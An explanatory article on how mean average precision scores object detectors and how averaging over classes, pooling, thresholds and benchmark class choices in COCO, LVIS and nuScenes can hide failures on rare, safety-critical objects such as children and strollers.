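# Mean average precision and safety: how averaged scores hide rare failures, and what AI evaluation reports should disclose

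## How an object detector is scored

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image or a 3D scan and marking where each one is. A self-driving car needs it to notice pedestrians and cyclists, and software that reads scanned documents uses it to tell a table from a heading. Researchers compare detectors mostly by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 or, on many leaderboards, from 0 to 100. The score is an average across the detector's levels of confidence, across kinds of object, and often across several standards of how closely a predicted box must fit. People also cite mAP in claims about safety, and how well it supports those claims depends on the arithmetic behind it, which is simple enough to do by hand.

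### What a detector puts out

Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe the detector's job in driving as both classifying and locating each road user, frame by frame, from camera images, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Each prediction consists of a box, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. The box is a flat rectangle in a photograph and a block with length, width, height and heading in a 3D scan.

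The confidence looks like a probability, but it is often inaccurate. A well-calibrated detector's predictions at confidence 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time, yet Feng and colleagues cite work that found many neural networks over- or under-confident. Average precision doesn't detect this fault within a class because it uses the confidences only to rank predictions, so halving all of them leaves the score unchanged. Their values do matter in a car on the road, because its engineers have to choose an operating threshold, the confidence level above which the car acts on a prediction.

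### When a prediction counts as right

Before any scoring, human annotators draw a box around every relevant object in the test images. The scoring software then compares the detector's boxes with theirs, usually by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. IoU falls quickly as two boxes move out of alignment. If two boxes of the same size start in the same position and one shifts sideways by a fifth of its width, the IoU falls to 0.67. A shift of a third lowers it to 0.50.

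In PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that ran from 2005 to 2012 and set the pattern for later ones, a prediction matched a real object if it had the right class and an IoU above 0.5. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they set this threshold low on purpose because the annotators' boxes are themselves inexact. For example, it is hard to say exactly where the box should go around a person with arms and legs spread.

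A prediction that matches a real object is a true positive. One that matches nothing is a false positive, and so is a second box on an object that another prediction has already matched; in VOC, five boxes on one dog counted as one right answer and four wrong ones. A real object that no prediction matches is a false negative. True negatives, familiar from medical testing, do not exist here. As Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, point out, any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector rightly does not draw, and nobody can count them. That rules out plain accuracy and the usual false-alarm rate, both of which need the number of true negatives. Two ratios remain:

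precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the detector's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. In a car, a detector with low recall on cyclists misses many of them, and one with low precision can make the car brake when nothing is there.

### Average precision for one class, worked through

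Precision and recall depend on how confident a prediction must be to count, so average precision (AP) takes every possible cut-off into account. Suppose the test images contain five bicycles and a detector returns seven boxes labelled "bicycle". A box can match a bicycle if their IoU is at least 0.5. The software sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall at each step.

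| Rank | Confidence | Result | Right so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right: first bicycle | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Right: second bicycle | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Wrong: overlaps the fifth bicycle, but IoU is only 0.35 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Right: third bicycle | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 | Wrong: second box on the first bicycle | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
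| 6 | 0.40 | Wrong: a railing | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.30 | Right: fourth bicycle | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Each row also corresponds to a possible operating threshold. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.6 keeps the first four predictions, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60.

A plot of precision against recall is jagged, because each wrong prediction lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while each correct one raises both (unless precision is already perfect). The standard way to smooth the curve is interpolation, which gives each level of recall the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any greater one. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 textbook on search engines, justifies this on the grounds that almost anyone would look at a few more documents if that raised the share of useful ones.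 After interpolation, the bicycle curve is a staircase, with precision at 1.00 up to recall 0.40, 0.75 up to 0.60, and 0.57 up to 0.80. Beyond that, precision is zero because the detector never properly finds the fifth bicycle at any confidence.

AP is the area under the staircase:

AP = 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.66

Missing one bicycle in five caps the score at 0.80, however well the detector does on the rest. The false positives lower it by another 0.14. A false positive ranked below the last correct detection would not have lowered the score.

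The result also depends on two choices unrelated to the detector. One is how finely the software samples the curve. VOC at first averaged the precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), which gives the bicycles 0.69 instead of 0.66; from 2010 it used every point on the curve. COCO, the competition that succeeded VOC as the main test, samples 101 levels, according to the survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), which would give the bicycles 0.67. In a larger example with 24 predictions and 15 real objects, Padilla and colleagues get 26.8% with the eleven-level method and 24.6% with the full curve. They complain that many papers omit which method was used.

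The choice of IoU threshold can matter far more. If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the third prediction in the table counts as detecting the fifth bicycle. The detector has then found all five bicycles, four of them before its first mistake. Its predicted boxes are the same, but its AP rises from 0.66 to 0.94.

### From one class to the mean

The software repeats this calculation for every class and takes the plain average:

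mAP = (AP of class 1 + AP of class 2 + … + AP of class N) ÷ N

If a detector has an AP of 0.93 on cars, 0.81 on pedestrians and 0.66 on a third class, its mAP is (0.93 + 0.81 + 0.66) ÷ 3 = 0.80. Each class has the same weight, whether the test images contain five examples of it or fifty thousand. Papers and leaderboards that follow COCO often write "AP" for the mean over classes, so readers have to check whether a table reports the score for one class or the mean.

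A detector's output on cars can affect its score on bicycles, although in principle the two are independent. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a limit on the number of boxes per image, which benchmarks set to keep files small and which all classes share. In the paper's toy example, the limit is two boxes, and the detector is certain of two objects of class A and 80% sure of one object of class B. If it submits its two most confident boxes, it scores 1.0 on A and 0 on B, for a mean of 0.5. If it instead drops one certain detection of A to make room for B, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, and the expected mAP rises to 0.65 even though the detector has given a worse answer.

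Limiting the number of boxes per image lowers mAP when a dataset has many classes. On LVIS, which has more than a thousand classes, Dave and colleagues raised the limit from 300 boxes per image to 5,000. One detector's mAP rose from 22.6 to 26.0 overall, and from 12.6 to 19.7 on the rarest classes. On COCO, which has 80 classes, lifting the limit changed almost nothing. Dave and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each class.

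### The matching rules of VOC, COCO and nuScenes

Two mAP figures are comparable only if they come from the same test data and matching rule, and common matching rules differ a good deal.

Under the VOC rule there is one threshold, IoU 0.5, and a loose box earns as much as a perfect one. COCO replaced this with ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The software computes an AP for each class at each threshold and averages the lot, as *HybriDLA* (2025), a paper on analysing document layouts, sets out:

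mAP = sum of AP over all classes and all ten thresholds ÷ (number of classes × 10)

The box shifted by one-fifth has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as a full hit in VOC. In COCO it is a hit at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and a false positive at the other six. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) links the move from one threshold to ten to a greater interest in how accurately detectors place their boxes. The move can also reverse a ranking. In a comparison on COCO that Padilla and colleagues reprint, the detector YOLOv3 beats a version of Faster R-CNN by 57.9 to 55.7 at IoU 0.5 but loses by 33.0 to 34.9 over the ten thresholds. Which detector is better depends on whether the user needs to know that an object is present or exactly where its edges are.

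The choice of classes also affects the score. In *Microsoft COCO*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) say they dropped candidate categories for which they could not easily collect more than 5,000 examples. A COCO score therefore mostly measures how well a detector finds common objects.

One of the main public tests for driving is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore with camera, lidar and radar data. Instead of IoU, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) uses the distance on the ground between the centres of the predicted and real boxes, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. One reason was that a small position error can reduce IoU to zero for a small object. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the prediction is 60 centimetres off to one side, the boxes do not overlap, and VOC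 and COCO rules count both a missed person and a false detection. Under the nuScenes rule, the same prediction fails at the 0.5-metre limit but counts as correct at the other three. That seems more accurate, since the detector did find a person near the right place. Caesar and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison for camera-only systems, which tend to misjudge distance.

Three further details of nuScenes affect what its mAP can tell a reader about rare or difficult objects:

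- The mean covers ten of the 23 classes that the annotators marked.
- The software ignores every point on the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, to keep out noise. If no point is left, the class gets an AP of exactly zero, so a detector that finds 9% of some class scores the same on it as one that finds none.
- Objects that returned no lidar or radar signal do not count, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a recent paper that uses the benchmark. A pedestrian whom neither sensor picked up is not a miss, even if the cameras had a clear view.

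nuScenes also publishes a combined figure, the nuScenes Detection Score. Half of its weight is mAP. The other half comes from errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (whether a person is sitting or standing, for instance), and the software measures those only on objects that the detector found.

### From search engines to leaderboards

Average precision comes from information retrieval, the study of search. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and AP measures how highly it ranks the relevant ones. Researchers at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, averaged AP over many queries, weighting each equally, and valued this mean because it was stable and separated good systems from bad ones. VOC used AP to score detectors, with object classes in place of queries. In 2007 Everingham and colleagues extended it to the competition's other main task, deciding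 whether an image contains a given object, partly so that both tasks would have the same measure. The earlier measure for that second task, the area under the ROC curve (which plots the share of true cases found against the false-alarm rate), had stopped being useful because many entrants scored above 95%. Everingham and colleagues computed a separate score for each of the twenty classes and let teams enter for cars alone. Averaging the twenty scores gives a single number for ranking competitors. Padilla and colleagues report that most detection competitions now rank teams by AP or a measure derived from it. COCO made the ten-threshold mean its main measure, and a recent survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), calls that version a standard of the field.

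mAP is now also the normal measure where people's safety is at stake. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal for detecting pedestrians who use mobility aids, applies the COCO measures to its nine categories and reports mAP for each category as well as overall. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the entry for mAP states that the metric "addresses Robustness, Safety". It explains that a high score reflects reliable detection "under typical conditions", and that the metric "indirectly contributes to Safety" by helping people pick out reliable models. A disclaimer adds that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools and metrics in the catalogue, so the entry is better evidence of how people present mAP than of any official judgement.

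It is fair to claim that, other things being equal, a car with a better detector is safer. But Everingham and colleagues scored the whole trade-off between precision and recall because they had no information about the "cost or risk" of different mistakes, and AP let them rank detectors without it. The twenty VOC classes included "person" and "potted plant", and a miss in either lowered the score by the same rule.

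## What averaging over classes hides and what it protects

Because the mean counts every class equally, no single class can move it far. With C classes, each has a weight of 1/C:

change in mAP = change in one class's AP ÷ C

If a detector scores 80 on nine classes and 0 on the tenth, its mAP is 72, which is low enough for someone to ask what went wrong. If it scores 80 on 79 classes and 0 on the eightieth, its mAP is 79. Compared with a rival that scores 80, it looks only slightly weaker, and few people would guess that it never finds one kind of object.

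Benchmarks vary widely in how many classes they average. At the low end, the self-driving company Waymo ranks entries in its *2D Detection* challenge by the mean of three APs, one each for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

| Benchmark | Classes in the mean | Fall in mAP if one class drops from 80 to 0 | mAP above which no class can be at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 2D | 3 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| nuScenes | 10 | 8.0 | 90.0 |
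| VOC | 20 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| COCO | 80 | 1.0 | 98.75 |
| LVIS | 1,203 | 0.07 | 99.92 |

The last column gives the score of a detector that is perfect on every class but one and scores zero on that one. Only a higher mAP proves that no class is at zero, and real detectors score far below that on the larger benchmarks. *VL-DINO* (2026), a paper on a detector that takes its class names as text, reports 57.5 on COCO for its best version after training on that dataset. A detector with 46 perfect classes and 34 at zero would get the same score. No real detector is that uneven, but readers can't rule it out from the mean alone.

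Averaging over classes can also rank a detector higher even though it is much worse on a safety-critical class. Suppose detector A scores 80 on each of the 80 COCO classes, while detector B scores 81 on 79 of them and 10 on "person". B's mAP is (79 × 81 + 10) ÷ 80 = 80.1, so B ranks above A.

Published results include milder versions of this. LVIS groups its classes by how many training images contain them, and *NoOVD* (2026) gives the split as 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent. In *VL-DINO*'s comparison table, the detector YOLO-Worldv2-L beats T-Rex2-T by 35.5 to 34.9 overall but trails by 25.6 to 32.7 on the rare classes. Two other detectors, YOLOEv8-L and OV-DEIM-L, tie at 35.9 overall, although their rare-class scores are 33.2 and 36.8. Some of these rare-class gaps may be due to chance, since rare classes have so few test examples, but the gaps can't be seen in the overall scores.

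### Why a pooled average hides more

It would be easy to blame equal weighting for all this and to count every object equally instead. For rare classes that is much worse. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 cars, of which a detector finds 95%, and 10 wheelchair users, of whom it finds none:

pooled recall = 9,500 ÷ 10,010 = 94.9%

class-averaged recall = (95% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 47.5%

If the detector found all ten wheelchair users, pooled recall would rise by 0.1 percentage points, to 95.0%, and class-averaged recall would rise by 50 percentage points.

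Both averages let a gain on one class make up for a loss on another, but they differ greatly in how large the gain must be. In a class average, a 70-point loss on one class is offset only by gains totaling 70 points on other classes. In the pooled average above, finding ten more cars out of 10,000 offsets no longer detecting any wheelchair users. Equal weighting therefore protects rare classes, but gains elsewhere can still hide a loss, especially when they are spread over many classes. With 79 other classes, a gain of only about 0.9 points on each offsets a 70-point loss.

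A pooled average measures the share of all objects in the test that the detector found. It would be the natural figure to use if every miss did the same harm and objects appeared in the test images in the same proportions as on the road, but neither condition holds for cars and wheelchair users.

LVIS shows how much the two kinds of average can differ on real data. Dave and colleagues report that, in its validation images, a rare class has 3.6 labelled objects on average and a frequent one has 569. By these counts, rare classes make up 28% of the classes but only about 0.5% of the objects, while frequent classes account for 94% of the objects.

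Dave and colleagues defined a pooled AP. To compute it, the software matches predictions to real objects class by class, as usual, then merges all the predictions into one list, sorts the list by confidence and draws a single precision-recall curve. Two of their experiments show that performance on rare classes has little effect on the pooled score.

One experiment compared random sampling of training images with a method that repeated images containing rare classes. The repetition raised class-averaged AP from 22.8 to 25.5 but barely changed pooled AP, so a team that looked only at pooled AP would have had little reason to use it.

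In the other, they calibrated a detector's confidences separately for each class. Pooled AP rose from 27.8 to 29.5 overall but fell from 16.1 to 12.8 on the rare classes. Many classes had too few examples to set any aside for calibration, so Dave and colleagues had used the training images. When they calibrated on the validation images instead, as a best case that nobody could achieve in practice, the same method raised the rare-class figure to 22.4.

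*PALIN* (2026), a new 3D detection benchmark that combines lidar with near-infrared images, still weights each class's AP by its number of examples, which comes close to pooling. It uses this weighted mean to choose which saved version of a detector to keep, so a version that improves on a common class can be chosen even if it gets worse on a less common one. *PALIN* also leaves out classes with very few examples, including motorcycles, because their scores would be unreliable. This is statistically sound, but it means that no figure in the results covers motorcycles. The benchmark does publish AP for each of the eight classes it keeps, so readers can check what the weighted mean hides about them.

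### Classes missing from the test images

A class can also drop out of the mean without anyone deciding to exclude it. AP depends on recall, which divides by the number of real objects, so AP is undefined for a class with no objects in the test images. The copy of COCO's evaluation code in the toolkit EasyCV starts every class at −1, skips any class with no test objects, and averages only the entries above −1. If a class has test objects but the detector never predicts it, the class gets 0 and stays in the mean. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) uses the same convention in medical imaging. It tests its scoring code on an empty class, for which the correct result is "not a number".

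Leaving a class with no test examples out of the average is mathematically right, but it means that removing examples can raise the score. A detector that scores 80 on nine classes and 0 on a tenth has an mAP of 72. Deleting every example of the tenth class from the test images raises the mAP to 80. False alarms for that class also stop counting, so the detector could report a wheelchair user in every frame without lowering its mAP.

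On LVIS the effect seems to be large. Recent papers often test on a subset called minival, which has 5,000 images according to *OV-DEIM* (2026), a paper on a fast text-prompted detector. The full validation set has 20,000. One version of the detector Grounding DINO scores 18.1 on the rare classes of minival, 23.3 on the common ones and 32.7 on the frequent ones. If all 1,203 classes counted, its mAP would be

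(337 × 18.1 + 461 × 23.3 + 405 × 32.7) ÷ 1,203 = 25.0

The published figure is 27.4. Weighting rare classes at about 9%, common ones at 42% and frequent ones at 49% reproduces it, and also fits the scores of the other detectors in the same table to within half a point. The weight for rare classes is probably this low because most of them have no examples in the smaller set and drop out of the average. Even if all 405 frequent classes are present, these weights imply that only about 75 of the 337 rare ones are. Rare classes may therefore account for less than a tenth of the score on a benchmark known for its long list of them.

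LVIS has a second gap of this kind. Checking every image for more than a thousand kinds of object would have taken too much labour, so the annotators labelled each class thoroughly in only some of the images. *LVIS* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the software scores each class only on its own subset. Accordingly, the evaluation code for the detector Detic, in a copy hosted by Hugging Face, discards a prediction if nobody recorded whether that class is in the image. This prevents correct predictions of unlabelled objects from counting as false alarms, but it also means that false alarms for a rare class lower its precision only in images that somebody checked for that class.

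### All thresholds in the score, one on the road

AP covers the whole range of confidences, but a deployed detector acts at one operating threshold. Suppose a detector finds every car and every wheelchair user in the test images. It gives real cars confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, and false car detections confidences below 0.4. Real wheelchair users get confidences between 0.2 and 0.35, and false detections of them get less than 0.1. Within each class, every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so both APs are 1 and so is the mAP. If the engineers set a threshold of 0.5 for both classes, the vehicle will respond to every car but to no wheelchair users.

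The standard score does not penalise this. Dave and colleagues give the similar case of a detector whose confidences are all above 0.5 for bananas and all below 0.5 for people. They proposed pooled AP partly to address this problem. Pooled AP ranks the predictions of all classes in one list, so a detector loses points if its false detections of cars rank above its correct detections of wheelchair users. But the loss is small if the test includes only ten wheelchair users.

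Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, met the threshold problem while building detectors to warn bus drivers in Alberta about moose, deer and other large animals. They point out that mAP treats the trade-off between precision and recall separately in each class, so it describes a system that can use a different threshold for every animal. They proposed two other measures:

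- For the first, they average precision over all classes at each shared threshold, do the same for recall, and report the value at the threshold where the two are equal. This is easier to interpret, since a result of 0.7 means that the detector finds 70% of the animals and is right 70% of the time, on average over species. It is still a class average, so a good result on bears can offset a bad one on moose.
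- For the second, they treat all animals as one class, on the grounds that a driver has to react in much the same way to any of them. That removes the penalty for confusing an elk with a moose. It also pools the results, so a species with few test images has hardly any effect.

Engineers can set a separate threshold for each class, and in the wheelchair example a threshold of 0.15 would solve the problem. But to choose it, they need enough examples of wheelchair users to see how the confidence scores are distributed. The drop in rare-class scores after calibration suggests how poorly this can work when examples are scarce.

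Even within one class, fewer false alarms can offset more misses and leave AP unchanged. One detector could find 66 of 100 bicycles with no false alarms and never detect the other 34, for an AP of 0.66. Another could find 88 with a precision of 0.75 throughout, for an AP of 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66. The first misses almost three times as many bicycles, while the second produces about 29 false alarms. Which is safer depends on what the car does with a false alarm.

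In practice, AP does not quite cover all thresholds, because most detectors discard their least confident predictions before scoring. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), a paper on spotting drones, uses a confidence cut-off of 0.05 and warns that its absolute AP values are specific to that cut-off. In the five-bicycle example, a cut-off of 0.35 would remove the last correct prediction and lower the AP from 0.66 to 0.55.

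### Loose boxes and missed objects

COCO averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, so a detector that draws loose boxes can score about the same as one that misses most pedestrians, though these faults matter very differently on a road. Suppose one detector finds every pedestrian, with no false alarms, but draws its boxes a little too large, so that each has an IoU of 0.62 with the real one. Its predictions are all correct at the thresholds 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and all wrong at the other seven, so its AP is 1 at three thresholds and 0 at the rest, which averages 0.30. A second detector finds only 30% of pedestrians but draws perfect boxes around them. Its AP is about 0.30 at every threshold, so its COCO score for pedestrians is also about 0.30.

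A similar reversal occurs in the LVIS results in *GroundAnything* (2026), a paper on models that locate objects from text descriptions. The paper reports how many objects each model finds at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.95, along with F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | Recall at IoU 0.50 | Recall at IoU 0.95 | F1 at IoU 0.50 | F1 at IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 52.6 | 23.3 | 64.3 | 24.8 |
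| Rex-Omni | 58.5 | 17.8 | 65.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 8.9 |

Grounding DINO scores higher than Rex-Omni on the paper's combined F1, 52.6 to 46.7, but Rex-Omni finds about six more objects in every hundred if loose boxes count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, looks nearly useless at 0.95, although it finds the rough location of half the objects.

Tight boxes have some safety value, since a car that misjudges a pedestrian's position may steer or brake wrongly. But a single AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds cannot separate poorly placed boxes from missed objects. COCO's code already prints AP at IoU 0.50 alongside that average, and a reader who sees both can tell which fault is larger.

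Some benchmarks avoid part of the problem by setting different standards for different classes. *PALIN* follows KITTI, an older driving benchmark, in requiring an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists under its stricter rule, and 0.5 and 0.25 respectively under its looser one. These thresholds are more lenient for small objects, but a class average then combines scores that mean different things. An AP of 70 for pedestrians is not evidence that the detector locates them as precisely as it locates cars with the same AP.

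### The cap on predictions, and what LVIS uses now

In Dave and colleagues' toy case, which had a shared limit on predictions per image, dropping a certain detection raised a detector's expected mAP from 0.50 to 0.65. They then tried the trick on a real detector, which would normally submit its 300 most confident predictions for each LVIS image. They first kept only the top 10,000 predictions for each class across the whole validation set, then applied the 300-per-image limit.

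This removed many confident predictions of common objects such as people and replaced them with less confident predictions of rarer objects. Overall AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, and AP on the rare classes rose from 12.6 to 15.5. AP on frequent classes fell by just 0.1 points. The detector was unchanged, but the gain was about as large as that of a typical new method at a leading computer-vision conference.

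It followed that some published progress might consist of the same reshuffling. Dave and colleagues therefore proposed a corrected score, Fixed AP, which drops the limit per image and instead lets each class keep its top 10,000 predictions over the whole test set. Classes then no longer compete for space. They retested several popular techniques for helping rare classes under both rules:

- The best of the new training objectives had gained 2.4 points over the baseline under the old rule. Under the new one, it gained 0.8.
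- Retraining the last layer of the detector on a more balanced selection of images had gained up to 1.3 points, and almost all of that disappeared.
- Picking a class at random and then an image that contains it turned from a gain of 0.8 points over random sampling into a loss of 1.3.

Larger networks kept most of their advantage, which suggests that they detect objects better. The techniques that lost theirs had mainly raised the confidence of rare-class predictions relative to common ones. That has some value, since a deployed system with a single threshold depends on this balance. But the old score rewarded it by accident, and Fixed AP doesn't measure it, which is why Dave and colleagues suggested also reporting pooled AP.

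Five years later, practice is mixed. Detectron2, a detection toolkit from Facebook, still limits LVIS predictions to 300 per image by default. OpenMMLab's toolkit offers both scores, and its Fixed AP option follows the original proposal of 10,000 predictions per class (*Source code for mmdet.evaluation.metrics.lvis_metric*). Papers from 2026 also differ. *DETR-ViP* uses Fixed AP on LVIS and standard AP on COCO. *Ultralytics YOLO26* uses standard AP for outlining LVIS objects and Fixed AP for one of its tests of drawing boxes around them. *VL-DINO* and *OV-DEIM* report both, and the fixed score is usually about two points higher. Their tables give only Fixed AP for many older detectors, so a careless reader could easily compare one detector's fixed score with another's standard one.

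Papers also now use the name Fixed AP more loosely. *VL-DINO* allows 900 predictions per image and *OV-DEIM* allows 1,000, whereas the original had no limit per image. With 1,203 classes, neither limit allows even one prediction per class. *OV-DEIM* also adds 700 candidate boxes per image to the detector's usual 300, specifically to improve Fixed AP. Most of these boxes would be useless to a car. *VL-DINO*, *OV-DEIM* and *DETR-ViP* do not list pooled AP among their measures.

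Rare-class scores on LVIS have improved greatly. The larger VL-DINO model has a Fixed AP of 41.8 on rare classes and 40.1 on frequent ones, so the old gap has closed. Detectors like this one train on other large datasets and on text, so a class that is rare in LVIS's training images may be common in their other training data. The comparison also uses minival, which retains few of the rare classes.

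Publishing a score for each group of classes is better than publishing a single mean, but the rare-class score is also an average, so high scores on some rare classes can still hide low scores on others. The software already computes AP for every class to calculate the mean. Facebook's COCO evaluator prints all 80 class scores alongside the mean. OpenMMLab's standard LVIS evaluator can print a per-class table, but this option is off by default.

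## Rare classes in self-driving benchmarks

The most detailed measurements of what a detection score leaves out come from nuScenes, a driving benchmark that labels 23 object classes and averages its score over ten of them. Since 2022, researchers have retrained well-known detectors on the classes the benchmark drops or merges, and published a score for each class.

### How 23 classes become ten

Eight of the ten classes in the nuScenes mean, such as cars and traffic cones, are labelled classes in their own right. The other two are mergers, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*. Bendy and rigid buses become "bus", while adults, children, police officers and construction workers become "pedestrian". The benchmark ignores the remaining nine classes:

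- strollers and wheelchairs
- ambulances and police cars
- "personal mobility" devices such as skateboards and scooters
- "pushable-pullable" objects such as shopping carts and wheeled bins
- debris, animals and bicycle racks

A detector that misses every stroller therefore loses no points. The merging of adults and children into one pedestrian class is harder to spot, because a reader will assume that the pedestrian score reflects how well a detector finds children. By Liu and colleagues' count, the validation scenes contain 1,820 different adults (94% of the merged class), 85 construction workers, 19 children (1%) and 3 police officers. Merging works like a pooled average, so the pedestrian score in practice measures how well a detector finds adults.

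In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023, updated October 2026), Ma, Peri and colleagues tested CMT, a 2023 detector that combines camera and lidar data. Its average precision was 88.1 on the merged pedestrian class and 87.7 on adults alone, but 4.7 on children.

One reason to merge children and adults into a single "pedestrian" class is that a car must detect people of any age to avoid hitting them, and "pedestrian" is a correct label for a child. But when children make up 1% of the class, a detector could miss every child with little effect on the merged score.

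Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, proposed scoring 18 classes instead of 10. They split pedestrians back into separate classes and restored strollers, debris, personal mobility devices, pushable-pullable objects and emergency vehicles. They describe this as using all the annotated classes, but the list still omits wheelchairs, animals and bicycle racks. Wheelchairs had to be left out because the validation scenes contain none.

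### Scores on 18 classes

The 18-class protocol groups classes by number of labelled boxes. Common classes have more than 50,000, medium ones 5,000 to 50,000, and rare ones fewer than 5,000. Ma and colleagues retrained about twenty detectors on all 18 classes. The table lists five of these detectors, with the mean for each group.

| Detector | All 18 classes | Common (5) | Medium (7) | Rare (6) |
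|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021), lidar only | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| TransFusion (2022) | 39.8 | 73.9 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
| BEVFusion (2023) | 45.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| CMT (2023) | 44.4 | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| CCF (2026) | 47.1 | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |

CCF came four years after TransFusion, and both detectors combine cameras and lidar. CCF scores 5.9 points higher on common classes but 0.6 points lower on rare ones. CCF also ranks above BEVFusion overall, although BEVFusion does better on rare classes. Peri and colleagues observed in 2022 that lidar detectors that did well on common classes tended to do well on rare ones too. The longer list of detectors doesn't support that as a general rule, since CMT and CCF are level on common classes but CCF scores almost twice as high on rare ones.

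The group means still hide much of the variation between classes, so the table lists CMT's score for every class. The last column shows the scores of the best system in Ma and colleagues' study, which combines a lidar detector with a separate camera detector.

| Class | Group | In the standard ten-class benchmark | CMT | Lidar plus camera detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | common | own class | 88.6 | 88.5 |
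| Adult | common | merged into pedestrian | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Traffic cone | common | own class | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Barrier | common | own class | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Truck | common | own class | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Bus | medium | own class | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Motorcycle | medium | own class | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Bicycle | medium | own class | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Trailer | medium | own class | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| Construction vehicle | medium | own class | 36.9 | 40.0 |
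| Construction worker | medium | merged into pedestrian | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Pushable-pullable | medium | ignored | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Police officer | rare | merged into pedestrian | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | rare | ignored | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Child | rare | merged into pedestrian | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Debris | rare | ignored | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Personal mobility | rare | ignored | 4.1 | 42.3 |
| Stroller | rare | ignored | 0.9 | 45.4 |
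| **Mean** | | | **44.4** | **57.0** |

CMT's 18 scores add up to 799.3, which gives the mean of 44.4. The six rare classes contribute only 28.5 of that total. Without them the mean would be

(799.3 − 28.5) ÷ 12 = 64.2

On the standard ten classes, CMT scores 70.3. Its scores on the nine classes shared by both versions match to within 0.1 points between versions, so the detector is no worse on them after learning 18 classes. Nearly all of the 26-point difference between the two averages comes from which classes are included.

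This means averaging is only partly to blame. A third of the 18 classes score close to zero, which pulls the mean down to 44.4, low enough to make a reader suspicious. The 70.3 is reassuring because the benchmark's designers removed or merged those classes before anyone took an average.

Readers still can't tell from the 18-class mean which classes are failing. DeepInteraction, another detector in the study, averages 43.7, within a point of CMT. It scores 0.0 AP on police officers but 30.9 on strollers, where CMT scores 0.9.

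To help detectors learn rare classes, developers often paste extra copies of rare objects into the training scenes, but the detectors then tend to report those objects too often. Peri and colleagues switched the pasting off for the last five of twenty passes through the data. The CenterPoint detector's rare-class score rose from 4.3 to 7.4, while its common-class score fell from 77.1 to 73.8. The gains and losses nearly cancelled in the overall mean, which went from 40.4 to 40.3.

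Some of the low scores come from using designs made for ten classes. CenterPoint normally gives each group of similarly shaped classes its own set of output layers. When this design was extended to 18 classes, it averaged 31.2 and scored 0.1 on emergency vehicles. With a single set of output layers for all classes, it averaged 39.2 and scored 10.3 on emergency vehicles, though children stayed at 0.1. Peri and colleagues also had to halve the image resolution to fit TransFusion into memory, and say that more tuning might help it. The table therefore shows how established detectors perform when retrained on more classes. A company with its own data and a reason to improve stroller detection could probably do better.

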